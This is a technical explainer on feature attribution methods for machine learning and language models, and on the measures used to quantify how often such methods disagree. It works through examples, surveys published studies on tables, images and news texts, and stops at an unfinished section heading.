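# Disagreement among feature attribution methods on language models

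## What attribution methods compute

A feature attribution method explains a single prediction of a trained machine learning model by giving each part of the input a numerical score for how much it contributed to the output. For a film review that a classifier labels positive, the method might give "wonderful" a high score, "the" a score near zero and "slow" a negative one. Developers use these scores to check whether a model relies on something it should not. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a dataset in which the patient's ID number happens to predict the diagnosis. A model trained on it looks accurate in tests, but a high score for the ID reveals that the model relies on it.

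A *feature* is any part of the input that can receive a score, such as a table column, a pixel or a word. The *target score* is the single number, computed by the model, that the attribution explains. A classifier with ten classes produces ten numbers, so someone has to choose one, usually the logit of the predicted class (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities). The *baseline* is a reference input that stands for absent features. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify using one by arguing that people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. For images, their baseline is a black picture. The *attribution* is the list of scores the method assigns, one per feature, and sorting them ranks the features. In the formulas, f(x) is the target score for the input x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and x′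 is the baseline.

### Gradient methods

The simplest attribution is the gradient itself. The score of feature i is the partial derivative

∂f/∂xᵢ

which is the rate at which the target score changes when feature i changes by a tiny amount and everything else stays fixed. Some software takes the absolute value, which keeps the strength of the effect but loses its direction. Gradient×Input multiplies the derivative by the feature's value:

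xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Both formulas use the model's gradient only at the input itself, so their attributions can be badly wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2, the feature has raised the function from 0 to 1, but the curve is flat there, so the gradient and Gradient×Input are both 0. This problem is usually called saturation.

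Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature travels:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the flat-curve example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the feature gets a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the function. The scores of Integrated Gradients always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over discrete steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

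*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT. The method runs the model on the input and on a baseline, and records how much each neuron's activation differs between the two. It then uses these differences to assign credit for the change in the target score, working backward through the layers. Because DeepLIFT uses finite differences instead of derivatives, a feature can receive credit even where its gradient is zero. Its rules aim to satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions sum to the change in the target score.

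### Perturbation methods

Perturbation methods need no derivatives. They remove or replace features, run the model again and record what happens to the target score. Leave-one-out, also known as occlusion, does this for one feature at a time:

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to x′ᵢ)

Scores from removing one feature at a time are easy to interpret, since each is a measured change in the model's output. But they need not satisfy completeness. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network in which either of two features is enough to keep the output at its maximum. Removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so both get a score of zero.

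LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, removes features in random combinations. For text, it makes many copies of the input with random sets of words deleted, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear model g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ to the results. Here zᵢ is 1 if word i is present in the copy and 0 if it is not. The fit minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the copies, π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and Ω penalises complicated explanations. In their text experiments the penalty simply caps the number of words that can have a nonzero weight. The fitted weights w₁ to wₙ are the attribution.

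### Shapley values and their approximations

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Applied to a model, it works like this. Start from the baseline, switch the features to their real values one at a time in some order, and note how much the target score moves when feature i has its turn. The Shapley value of feature i is the average of that movement over all possible orders. Let v(S) be the target score when the features in a set S have their real values and the others have their baseline values, and let s be the number of features in S. Then

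φᵢ = Σ ( s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Within any one order the movements add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the averages do too, and completeness holds.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proves that Shapley values are the only additive scores (one weight per feature, as in LIME) that satisfy completeness and two further conditions. The first is that a missing feature gets a score of zero. The second is that a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. This is a strong argument for the formula, but the proof takes the treatment of absent features as given, so it does not determine which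 baseline to use.

The exact formula requires the target score for every one of the 2ⁿ sets of features, so in practice people approximate it. KernelSHAP, from the same paper, fits a linear model as LIME does, but gives a copy with s features present the weight

(n − 1) / ( C(n, s) · s · (n − s) )

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of n. If the fit covers every possible set and has no complexity penalty, the fitted weights equal the Shapley values exactly. Software samples a small fraction of the sets instead. LIME gives most weight to copies close to the full input, whereas KernelSHAP gives most weight to copies that keep nearly everything or nearly nothing.

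Two other approximations use the backward pass. Grad-SHAP draws a random baseline from the data and a random point on the line from that baseline to the input. In the notation of Sarpong and Commey's survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), it multiplies the gradient at that point by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) and averages over many draws. Grad-SHAP is therefore Integrated Gradients with many baselines instead of one. Deep-SHAP similarly averages DeepLIFT scores over several baselines, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains.

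### A linear example

For the model f = 3x₁ + x₂, the target score is 8 at the input x = (1, 5) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

For a target score of 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5), the gradient is (3, 1), so x₁ ranks first. Gradient×Input multiplies each gradient by its input and gives (3, 5), so x₂ ranks first. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also gives (3, 5), because the gradient is the same everywhere between the baseline and the input. Leave-one-out gives the same result, since setting x₁ to zero lowers the score from 8 to 5, a change of 3, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it from 8 to 3, a change of 5. The Shapley values are also (3, 5), because x₁ adds 3 and x₂ adds 5 whichever is added first.

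The ranking flips even though nothing about the model is uncertain. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) explain such a flip with two investments. One returns $1.05 per dollar invested and the other returns $10. If someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the final capital and the second $10,000. The gradient ranks the second investment higher, which is right for deciding where to put the next dollar, while Gradient×Input ranks the first higher, which is right for explaining where the existing money came from.

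The choice of baseline also matters, even for a linear model, where Integrated Gradients, leave-one-out and the Shapley value all reduce to the coefficient times (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), with x′ᵢ the baseline value. Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 4) therefore changes their scores from (3, 5) to (3, 1), and x₁ ranks first again. Ancona and colleagues proved that Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and leave-one-out coincide on linear models when the baseline is zero. Language models are far from linear, so this guarantee does not apply to them.

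### Tokens, embeddings and transformers

Software splits text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each one an ID number. The language model then looks up a learned vector, or list of numbers, for each ID, called the token's *embedding*. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention computes how much each position should draw on the others and adds a weighted mix of their vectors to the position's own. A small network then processes each vector separately. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) point out in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* that information from different tokens becomes increasingly mixed in higher layers, so attention weights there are an unreliable guide to which input tokens matter.

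Attention rollout estimates how much of each input token reaches each position in the top layer, assuming that the layers mix tokens linearly. It takes the matrix W of attention weights in each layer, forms A = 0.5W + 0.5I to account for the part of each vector that passes through unchanged, and multiplies these matrices together across the layers.

Transformers come in two main kinds. In an *encoder*, every position can use the whole text. An encoder classifier such as BERT typically adds a special token to the input and computes the class scores from that token's final vector, so one text yields one prediction and one natural target score. In a *decoder*, which generates text, each position can use only itself and earlier positions. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it to the input, and the model runs again. An answer of 100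 tokens therefore takes 100 predictions, each with its own target score, and the tokens already produced (the generated prefix) become features for later predictions. The usual target score is the log-probability of the generated token, which is the default in the attribution library Captum, according to its documentation page *LLM Attribution Classes*.

Gradient methods take the gradient with respect to token embeddings because embeddings are continuous, while token IDs are discrete and can't change by the tiny amounts a derivative requires. This gives each token hundreds or thousands of values, one per embedding dimension. For Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, summing these values gives one score per token and preserves completeness. For the plain gradient, a common choice is the length of the vector, which discards the sign.

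The baseline also becomes harder to choose. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros. They admit that it corresponds to no real text, but argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms. According to Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes, alternatives include padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text, and the choice can change the scores dramatically.

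### What the methods cost

A forward pass runs the model once from input to output. A backward pass computes derivatives of the target score with respect to all features at once, so the number of passes a gradient method needs does not depend on the number of features.

| Method | Passes for n features | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | no |
| Gradient×Input | 1 forward, 1 backward | only in special cases, such as linear models |
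| Integrated Gradients | m forward, m backward, for m steps | yes, up to numerical error |
| DeepLIFT | 2 forward, 1 backward | by design |
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 forward | no |
| LIME | N forward, for N perturbed copies | no |
| Exact Shapley value | 2ⁿ forward | yes |
| Shapley value from M random orders | about M · n forward | yes |
| KernelSHAP | M forward, for M sampled sets and one baseline | yes |
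| Grad-SHAP | M forward, M backward, for M draws | on average |
| Deep-SHAP | the cost of DeepLIFT for each baseline | by design |
| Attention rollout | 1 forward | no |

For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, leave-one-out takes 1,001 forward passes. Integrated Gradients takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes at the default setting in Captum's *Layer Attribution* documentation. Exact Shapley values already need more than a million forward passes for 20 features, so computing them for 1,000 is infeasible. With LIME, the user chooses the number of perturbed copies. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a random forest in under three seconds with 5,000 copies, but needed around ten minutes per prediction for an image network. *AtMan* (2023), a paper on a less computationally demanding perturbation method, estimates that LIME and SHAP need several hundred thousand forward passes and considers this impractical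 for large language models. Attention rollout takes very little computation, but it ignores the model's output probabilities, so in its basic form it gives the same ranking for every target score.

Someone who can only send text to a model and read its output probabilities cannot compute a gradient, so they have to use a perturbation method. The choice of method matters because different methods often ranked features differently on older models. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) compared six methods on models including logistic regression, image networks and recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, and found frequent conflicts. Transformers mix information between tokens differently from any of those models, and decoders make a new prediction for every token they generate, so the methods could disagree either more or less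 on language models than they did on older ones.

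## How agreement between two attributions is measured

Before designing any measures, Krishna and colleagues asked 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work what they count as a disagreement. Twenty-one called the set of top features the most critical information in an attribution, and they typically look at the top 5 to 10. Nineteen also check the sign of each score, which shows whether a feature counts for or against the prediction. Eighteen check the order of the top features, and 16 check the order of particular features, such as whether salary matters more than credit score in a loan decision. Twenty-four said that raw scores from different methods are not directly comparable, since LIME, for example, returns the coefficients of a linear model while SHAP returns shares of a predicted probability.

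Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four compare only the top features in the two rankings, and the other two compare the order of a whole set of features.

### Comparing the top features

Let a and b be two attributions of the same input, which has n features. T(a) and T(b) are the sets of k features with the largest scores, ignoring signs. Feature agreement, or top-k overlap, is the share of the top k that the two attributions have in common:

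|T(a) ∩ T(b)| / k

The other three measures also divide by k, but they count a shared feature only if it meets a further condition:

- Rank agreement: the feature has the same rank in a and in b.
- Sign agreement: its score has the same sign in a and in b.
- Signed rank agreement: both the rank and the sign match.

All four measures range from 0 to 1. Rank agreement can be very low for attributions that most people would call similar. If one method ranks five features A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them E, A, B, C, D, the top-5 overlap is 1, but rank agreement is 0 because no feature has the same rank in both lists.

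Many papers use the Jaccard index instead of top-k overlap. It divides the number of shared features by the number of features that appear in either set:

|T(a) ∩ T(b)| / |T(a) ∪ T(b)|

When both sets have k features, overlap and the Jaccard index give the same information, because an overlap of F always gives a Jaccard index of F / (2 − F). But the Jaccard figures are lower. If two attributions share half of their top features, the overlap is 0.5 and the Jaccard index is 0.33, so anyone comparing a paper that reports overlap with one that reports the Jaccard index has to convert one figure into the other.

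### Comparing the whole ranking

The last two measures of Krishna and colleagues apply to any set of features that the user cares about, including all of them. Spearman's rank correlation depends on how far each feature moves between the two rankings. If dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of feature i and there are no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Pairwise rank agreement takes every pair of features and computes the share of pairs that both attributions put in the same order. Kendall's tau uses the same count on a different scale. With C pairs in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders,

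τ = (C − D) / ( n(n − 1)/2 )

Without ties, Kendall's tau is twice the pairwise rank agreement minus 1. Both tau and Spearman's ρ range from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, and average 0 for unrelated rankings. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) used tau to compare attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores, and later work on text also used it.

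Pearson's r uses the scores instead of the ranks. Writing ā and b̄ for the mean scores,

r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √( Σ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σ (bᵢ − b̄)² )

Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1. Multiplying all of one method's scores by the same positive number leaves r unchanged, which partly addresses data scientists' worry that scores from different methods aren't comparable. This property doesn't help if one method's scores are, say, roughly the squares of the other's.

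Researchers usually average a measure over many inputs, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does over its test data. An average tau near 0 can therefore mean that two methods' rankings are unrelated on every input, or that they match on half of the inputs and are reversed on the rest.

### A seven-token example

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, use a made-up example to show how far these measures can diverge. Two methods explain why a classifier labels a sentence positive:

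| | The | old | Japanese | movie | Rashomon | is | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Method B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

In both A and B, "great" explains the prediction and no other word matters much, so most readers would say that the two attributions agree. But they rank the other six words in exactly opposite orders. Of the 21 pairs that the seven tokens form, the 6 that include "great" are in the same order in both attributions and the other 15 are in opposite orders, so Kendall's tau is (6 − 15)/21 = −0.43. Pearson's r is 0.99, because "great" is so far above the mean in both lists that it dominates every sum in the formula.

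The other measures, calculated from the same scores, fall almost everywhere in between:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Top-k overlap, k = 1 | 1.00 |
| Top-k overlap, k = 3 | 0.33 |
| Rank agreement, k = 5 | 0.20 |
| Jaccard index, k = 3 | 0.20 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.29 |
| Spearman's ρ | −0.25 |
| Kendall's tau | −0.43 |
| Pearson's r | 0.99 |

### Rank correlation or Pearson's r

Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson's r. They argue that the relative importance of features matters more than their exact order, and that a little noise can reorder features with close scores. This happens among the many unimportant words at the bottom of the ranking, and also at the top when several words have nearly equal scores. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) had already objected to Kendall's tau because of the reordering among unimportant words. *Are Your Explanations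 Reliable?* (2023) adds that tau and Spearman's ρ change by the same amount whether the first two features swap places or the last two do.

The problem also occurs with real attributions. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) shows a sentence from a film review on which several methods highlight roughly the same words, and nearly all of them mark "technically" as important. Yet the average tau between the methods on that sentence is 0.01.

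Kendall's tau tends to be closer to zero than Pearson's r, even when there is no long tail of unimportant features. For two variables that follow a joint normal distribution, tau equals (2/π) · arcsin r, so an r of 0.54 corresponds to a tau of 0.36. Jukić and colleagues find that r is consistently higher than tau on their models, and take this as a sign that tau penalises trivial differences. In one of their comparisons, r is 0.54 and tau is 0.35. Attribution scores are rarely normal, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it suggests that much of the gap could come from the scales of the two measures, which would weaken this evidence for r. Neely and colleagues also computed Spearman and Pearson correlations, and report similar results to those with Kendall's tau.

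Pearson's r also has drawbacks. One large shared score can hide a disagreement that a user would care about. Suppose two methods both give "great" a score of 1, but one gives 0.3 to "old" and the other gives 0.3 to "movie", with all other scores zero. The methods disagree completely about the second most important word, yet r is 0.89. The measure is also unstable when all the scores are nearly equal, as *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) points out. The differences from the mean are then tiny, and noise can determine the result.

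Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found a similar problem with Euclidean distance, another measure that depends on the size of the scores. They ran the same SHAP method repeatedly on the same model and input, changing only the random sample of background data, and set a reference level for each measure. For a transformer trained on a table of loan data, about 0% of the pairs of runs exceeded the reference level for Euclidean distance, but 49% exceeded the one for the top three features. In 43% of the pairs, the top feature itself differed. Although the study compared runs of one method, its finding also applies to comparisons between methods, because two attributions can have similar scores and still give a user different top features.

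Some rank measures put more weight on the top of the list, which is a compromise between the two positions. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a weighted version of Kendall's tau, in which pairs that include a highly ranked item count for more. Rank-biased overlap averages the top-k overlap over every depth of the ranking. In the form that Hwang and colleagues use, it is

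(1 − p) Σ pᵏ⁻¹ Fₖ + pⁿ

where Fₖ is the overlap at depth k, the sum runs from k = 1 to n, and a smaller p (between 0 and 1) gives more weight to the top. On the seven-token example, the weighted tau is −0.02 and rank-biased overlap with p = 0.5 is 0.73. So even measures designed for this purpose can differ widely, and someone still has to choose the weights.

The choice of similarity measure can decide the outcome of a study. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) compared LIME attributions before and after small edits to a description of medical symptoms, such as replacing "vomit" with "puked". The similarity of the two attributions ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, depending on the measure. The 0.10 comes from a measure they call Kendall's tau, but it counts the positions at which the two lists hold different words,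 so it is closer to rank agreement. They then searched for edits that would push the similarity below 0.50. On a set of short tweets, the search succeeded every time with their version of Kendall's tau, 88% of the time with the Jaccard index and never with a weighted Jaccard index.

The right measure depends on the purpose. Pearson's r is suitable for checking whether two methods distribute importance in roughly the same way. If users will see only the top five words, the right measure is top-5 overlap.

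### Chance levels

Another problem with top-k overlap is that even two random rankings share some of their top features. With n features in total, each feature in the top k of one ranking has a k/n chance of being in the top k of the other, so the expected overlap is k/n. This fraction depends heavily on the type of data. Krishna and colleagues used the top 5 of 7 columns for a table of criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset) and the top 11 words for news texts, a quarter of the average text length. The table below gives calculated values, not measured results, for these two settings and for a long prompt.

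| Input | k | n | Overlap expected by chance | Lowest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 5 | 7 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| News text | 11 | 44 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Long prompt | 20 | 20,000 | 0.001 | 0 |

With 7 columns, two top-5 sets must share at least 3, so the overlap can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Two random rankings overlap by 0.8 or more about half the time. For the long prompt, only about one random pair in 50 would share any top tokens.

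A raw overlap of 0.8 on the table is therefore less impressive than 0.6 on the news text. One way to adjust for this is to subtract the chance level and divide by the largest possible improvement over it:

(observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

After this correction, the table's 0.8 becomes 0.30 and the news text's 0.6 becomes 0.47. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) applies a similar correction, Fleiss' kappa, to the top-k features of different models. A kappa of 0 means the models agree no more than they would by chance, and a negative value means they agree less than that.

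The other measures have chance levels too. For rank agreement, the chance level is 1/n for any k, which is 0.14 for 7 columns and 0.02 for 44 words. For pairwise rank agreement, it is 0.5.

Unrelated rankings have an average correlation of 0 regardless of input length, which makes rank correlations easier to compare across datasets. But chance correlations vary much more on short inputs. For unrelated rankings without ties, the standard deviation of Kendall's tau is 0.32 for 7 features, 0.17 for 19 and 0.02 for 761. The −0.43 in the seven-token example could therefore easily have occurred by chance. Jain and Wallace's results show the same effect. On film review sentences averaging 19 tokens, the mean tau between attention and gradients was about 0.4, but around 59% of the individual correlations were statistically significant. On news articles averaging 761 tokens, the mean was 0.20, yet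 99% were significant.

Better-than-chance agreement is an easy standard to meet, however, since two methods that agree only that commas are unimportant will meet it. Hwang and colleagues set a more demanding standard for their rank measures. They shuffle one ranking by a controlled amount to make noisy copies, and use the typical distance between two such copies as the reference. The result depends on how much noise they choose to allow.

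### Choosing k

The choice of k affects how much two attributions appear to agree. In the seven-token example, the top-k overlap for k from 1 to 7 is 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25, 0.60, 0.83 and 1. The overlap rises after k = 4 only because larger sets drawn from the same seven tokens must share more of them, and from k = 4 onward each value is the lowest possible. Rank agreement falls steadily from 1 to 0.14 as k grows, because "great" is the only word that keeps its rank. Krishna and colleagues also found that rank agreement fell as k grew on the COMPAS data. Reporting only one measure at one k can therefore mislead readers about whether methods agree more or less further down the list.

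Using the same k for every text can also exclude a word whose score is almost equal to that of the last word included, or include words that barely matter. A fixed threshold, such as counting every token that scores above 0.1, has a different weakness, because scores tend to be smaller in longer sentences.

In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) propose letting k vary with the input and the method. Their procedure selects peaks, which are tokens that score higher than both of their neighbours in the sentence and higher than the sentence average. The number of peaks is the dynamic k. The peaks are not always the k highest-scoring tokens. If two adjacent tokens both score highly, the procedure keeps only the higher one, and it may include a lower-scoring token elsewhere that stands out from its surroundings.

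Kamp and colleagues measured agreement among any number of methods at once. They gave each token a relevance score, the share of methods that select it, and averaged this score over all tokens that at least one method selects. For two methods, the average is (1 + J)/2, where J is the Jaccard index, so two methods with no selected tokens in common still score 0.5. Their experiments used DistilBERT, a small transformer encoder, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The inputs averaged 21 tokens, of which human annotators had highlighted about 4 as important. The six methods were the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, each with and without multiplication by the token embeddings, plus LIME and Partition SHAP, a Shapley approximation.

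With a fixed k, LIME and Partition SHAP agreed with each other most, especially when k was small. Pairs that included Integrated Gradients or Gradient×Input agreed least, but their agreement rose as k grew. Dynamic k mainly helped these two methods. The gains, which Kamp and colleagues sum over comparisons with other methods, depend on which fixed k serves as the reference:

| Fixed k used for comparison | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
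|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain for Gradient×Input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Gain for Integrated Gradients | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

For fixed values above 5 there was no gain. Part of the improvement may also be due to chance. Dynamic k averaged 4.5 tokens for Partition SHAP but 7.3 for Integrated Gradients. Two random selections of 7 tokens out of 21 share a third of their tokens on average, compared with 19% for two selections of 4, and the agreement score is not corrected for this. Dynamic k is more clearly useful when nobody knows a sensible k in advance. Its values were not far from the 4 tokens that people highlighted, and the procedure found them without human annotations.

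Peak detection needs features in a meaningful order, so it makes no sense for a table, where rearranging the columns would change the peaks. It also keeps isolated tokens, while people often think in phrases. Kamp and colleagues tested it on only one model and one task, with short inputs. In a prompt of 20,000 tokens, even one peak per hundred tokens would give a k of 200, far more than the 5 to 10 features the data scientists said they look at.

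The total score can determine k instead. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) selects the smallest set of words whose scores add up to a given percentage of the total. This works for any kind of feature and gives a short list when a few words have most of the total score. On the seven-token example, a threshold of 75% selects only "great" for both methods, so the overlap is 1. At 90%, each method selects three words, and "great" is the only word they share.

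## Disagreement on tabular data, images and recurrent text models

The 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed worked for technology and finance companies in the United States. Twenty-two said that they almost always run several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 said that they had often seen the methods disagree. To find out how large the disagreements are, Krishna and colleagues applied their six measures to models of a kind that was common in 2022:

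| Data | What the model predicts | Inputs explained | Features | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | whether a defendant has a high risk score | 1,482 | 7 columns | logistic regression, neural network, random forest, gradient-boosted trees |
| German Credit | whether a loan applicant is a good risk | 200 | 20 columns | the same four |
| AG News | the topic of a news text | 7,600 | about 44 words | LSTM, a recurrent network |
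| PASCAL VOC photographs | which of 1,000 ImageNet categories an image shows | 1,449 | pixels or larger regions | ResNet-18, a convolutional image network |

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients. Random forests and boosted trees have no usable gradients, so only LIME and KernelSHAP work on them. They increased the number of samples until the attributions barely changed. On COMPAS they ran KernelSHAP on all 128 sets of features, which gives exact Shapley values, so sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement there.

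### Tables

On the COMPAS neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. With only 7 features, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.41, so even two methods that agree fairly well on average could occasionally have a negative correlation.

The plain gradient and SmoothGrad gave similar rankings to each other, as did Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. This pattern held for every measure, every k and both models that have gradients, including the logistic regression.

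The methods disagree on the logistic regression for the same reason as in the linear example 3x₁ + x₂. The gradient ignores the values of the columns, while Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients use them, so the rankings can differ even if no method is wrong. Sarpong and Commey similarly note that the plain gradient and KernelSHAP compute different quantities, so their results need not agree.

The methods disagreed more on German Credit than on COMPAS. Rank agreement was lower at the top 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the features, for both the logistic regression and the neural network. Krishna and colleagues suggest that this is because German Credit's 20 features allow many more rankings than COMPAS's 7. However, part of the drop would occur even with random rankings, since the agreement expected by chance falls from 0.14 to 0.05.

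Other measurements on tabular data vary widely. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports that, for tree-based models on the Adult Income census data, most methods shared nine of their top ten features. But the standard version of that dataset has only 14 columns, so two random sets of ten would share about seven. On the same dataset, *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) shows a prediction where SHAP gives the first column a large score, while DiCE, which searches for input changes that would flip the prediction, gives the ninth column the largest.

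*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations of a neural network that detects attacks in records of network traffic. On one dataset, LIME and SHAP had a Spearman correlation of −0.14, while versions of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients that used the same rule to choose a baseline correlated above 0.91. Both comparisons used the same data and network, so the difference must come from the methods and their settings.

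### News texts

The LSTM assigned news texts to one of four topics with 91% accuracy. Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words and found rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. They describe this as disagreement on over 90% of the top features, but rank agreement can be low even when two methods share top words. For the plain gradient and Gradient×Input, the overlap was 0.61, compared with 0.25 expected by chance.

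These two methods disagreed strongly on the tables. On the LSTM, the gradient methods generally had high rank correlations with one another, though Integrated Gradients was the furthest from the rest. One possible reason for the closer agreement is that a word is represented by an embedding rather than a single value. In a table, an unusually large value, such as a very long prison stay, can move a column with a small gradient to the top of the Gradient×Input ranking. If the embeddings of different words have similar lengths, multiplying by them would change the ranking less.

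The perturbation methods also differed from each other. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were between 0.4 and 0.6, while KernelSHAP's were between 0.2 and 0.4. LIME was also closest to the other methods on tabular data.

### Images and the size of the features

For images, LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions (super-pixels), while the gradient methods scored individual pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and shared 95% of their top regions. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001, and the other pairs of gradient methods also disagreed strongly.

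The high agreement on regions is not very surprising. The regions come from people's outlines of the objects in each photograph, so most images contain only a few, and often one clearly matters most. LIME and KernelSHAP are also similar methods, differing mainly in how they weight the perturbed copies.

Agreement between two methods can depend heavily on the size of the features being compared. Suppose a dog fills half of a 50,000-pixel image, roughly the size of a standard ResNet-18 input. Two methods each give the dog's pixels a score of 0.1 and all other pixels 0, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Pixel by pixel, the two attributions have a correlation of only 0.0025. But adding up the scores in each region gives about 2,500 for the dog and about 0 for the background under both methods, with a standard deviation of around 160, so both methods rank the dog as more important.

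A pixel-level correlation near zero does not rule out agreement about objects. Krishna and colleagues compared one set of methods on regions and the gradient methods on pixels, so it is unclear whether the gradient methods agreed about objects. A fairer test would add up the gradient methods' pixel scores over the same regions. The same issue comes up in text, where the features can be tokens, words or sentences.

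LIME and SHAP do not always agree this well on images. *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026) compares LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM on pictures of blood smears. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer of the network to produce a coarse heat map. The rank correlation between LIME and SHAP was 0.48, and the average over the three pairs of methods was 0.52. In one picture, Grad-CAM highlighted a staining artefact at the edge, LIME highlighted the body of the parasite, and SHAP spread its scores over the whole image.

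Results from convolutional networks may also not carry over to newer image models. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested the quality of 13 attribution methods on eight image networks and found that the methods' ranking on convolutional networks did not reliably predict their ranking on vision transformers.

### How practitioners choose between conflicting attributions

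Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study of what people do when attributions conflict. The introduction of their paper gives 24 participants, but the description of the study gives 25. The higher number is probably right, because it matches the breakdown into 13 academics and 12 people from industry.

Each participant saw five pairs of attributions for the COMPAS neural network. For every pair of methods, Krishna and colleagues had picked the defendant for whom the two rankings correlated most strongly. Even so, participants said in 68% of responses that the attributions mostly or completely disagreed. Everyone who saw the plain gradient next to SmoothGrad thought the two agreed at least to some extent, and everyone who saw the plain gradient next to Integrated Gradients thought they disagreed, which matches the measured results.

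Participants who saw a disagreement could pick one of the two methods or answer "it depends", and they answered "it depends" 38% of the time. They picked KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient×Input in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was. In another 23%, participants said that LIME and SHAP are the right tools for tabular data, and in 32% they said that one attribution matched their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is risky, because a developer who rejects attributions that look odd will also reject the ones that reveal a real fault in the model.

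The paper also reports that 86% of responses described an arbitrary rule for resolving disagreements or no way of resolving them. This figure covers only the 14 participants who said they had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven had a personal rule, such as preferring well-documented software; five had no answer; and two used a measure of faithfulness.

### Simulations with known effects

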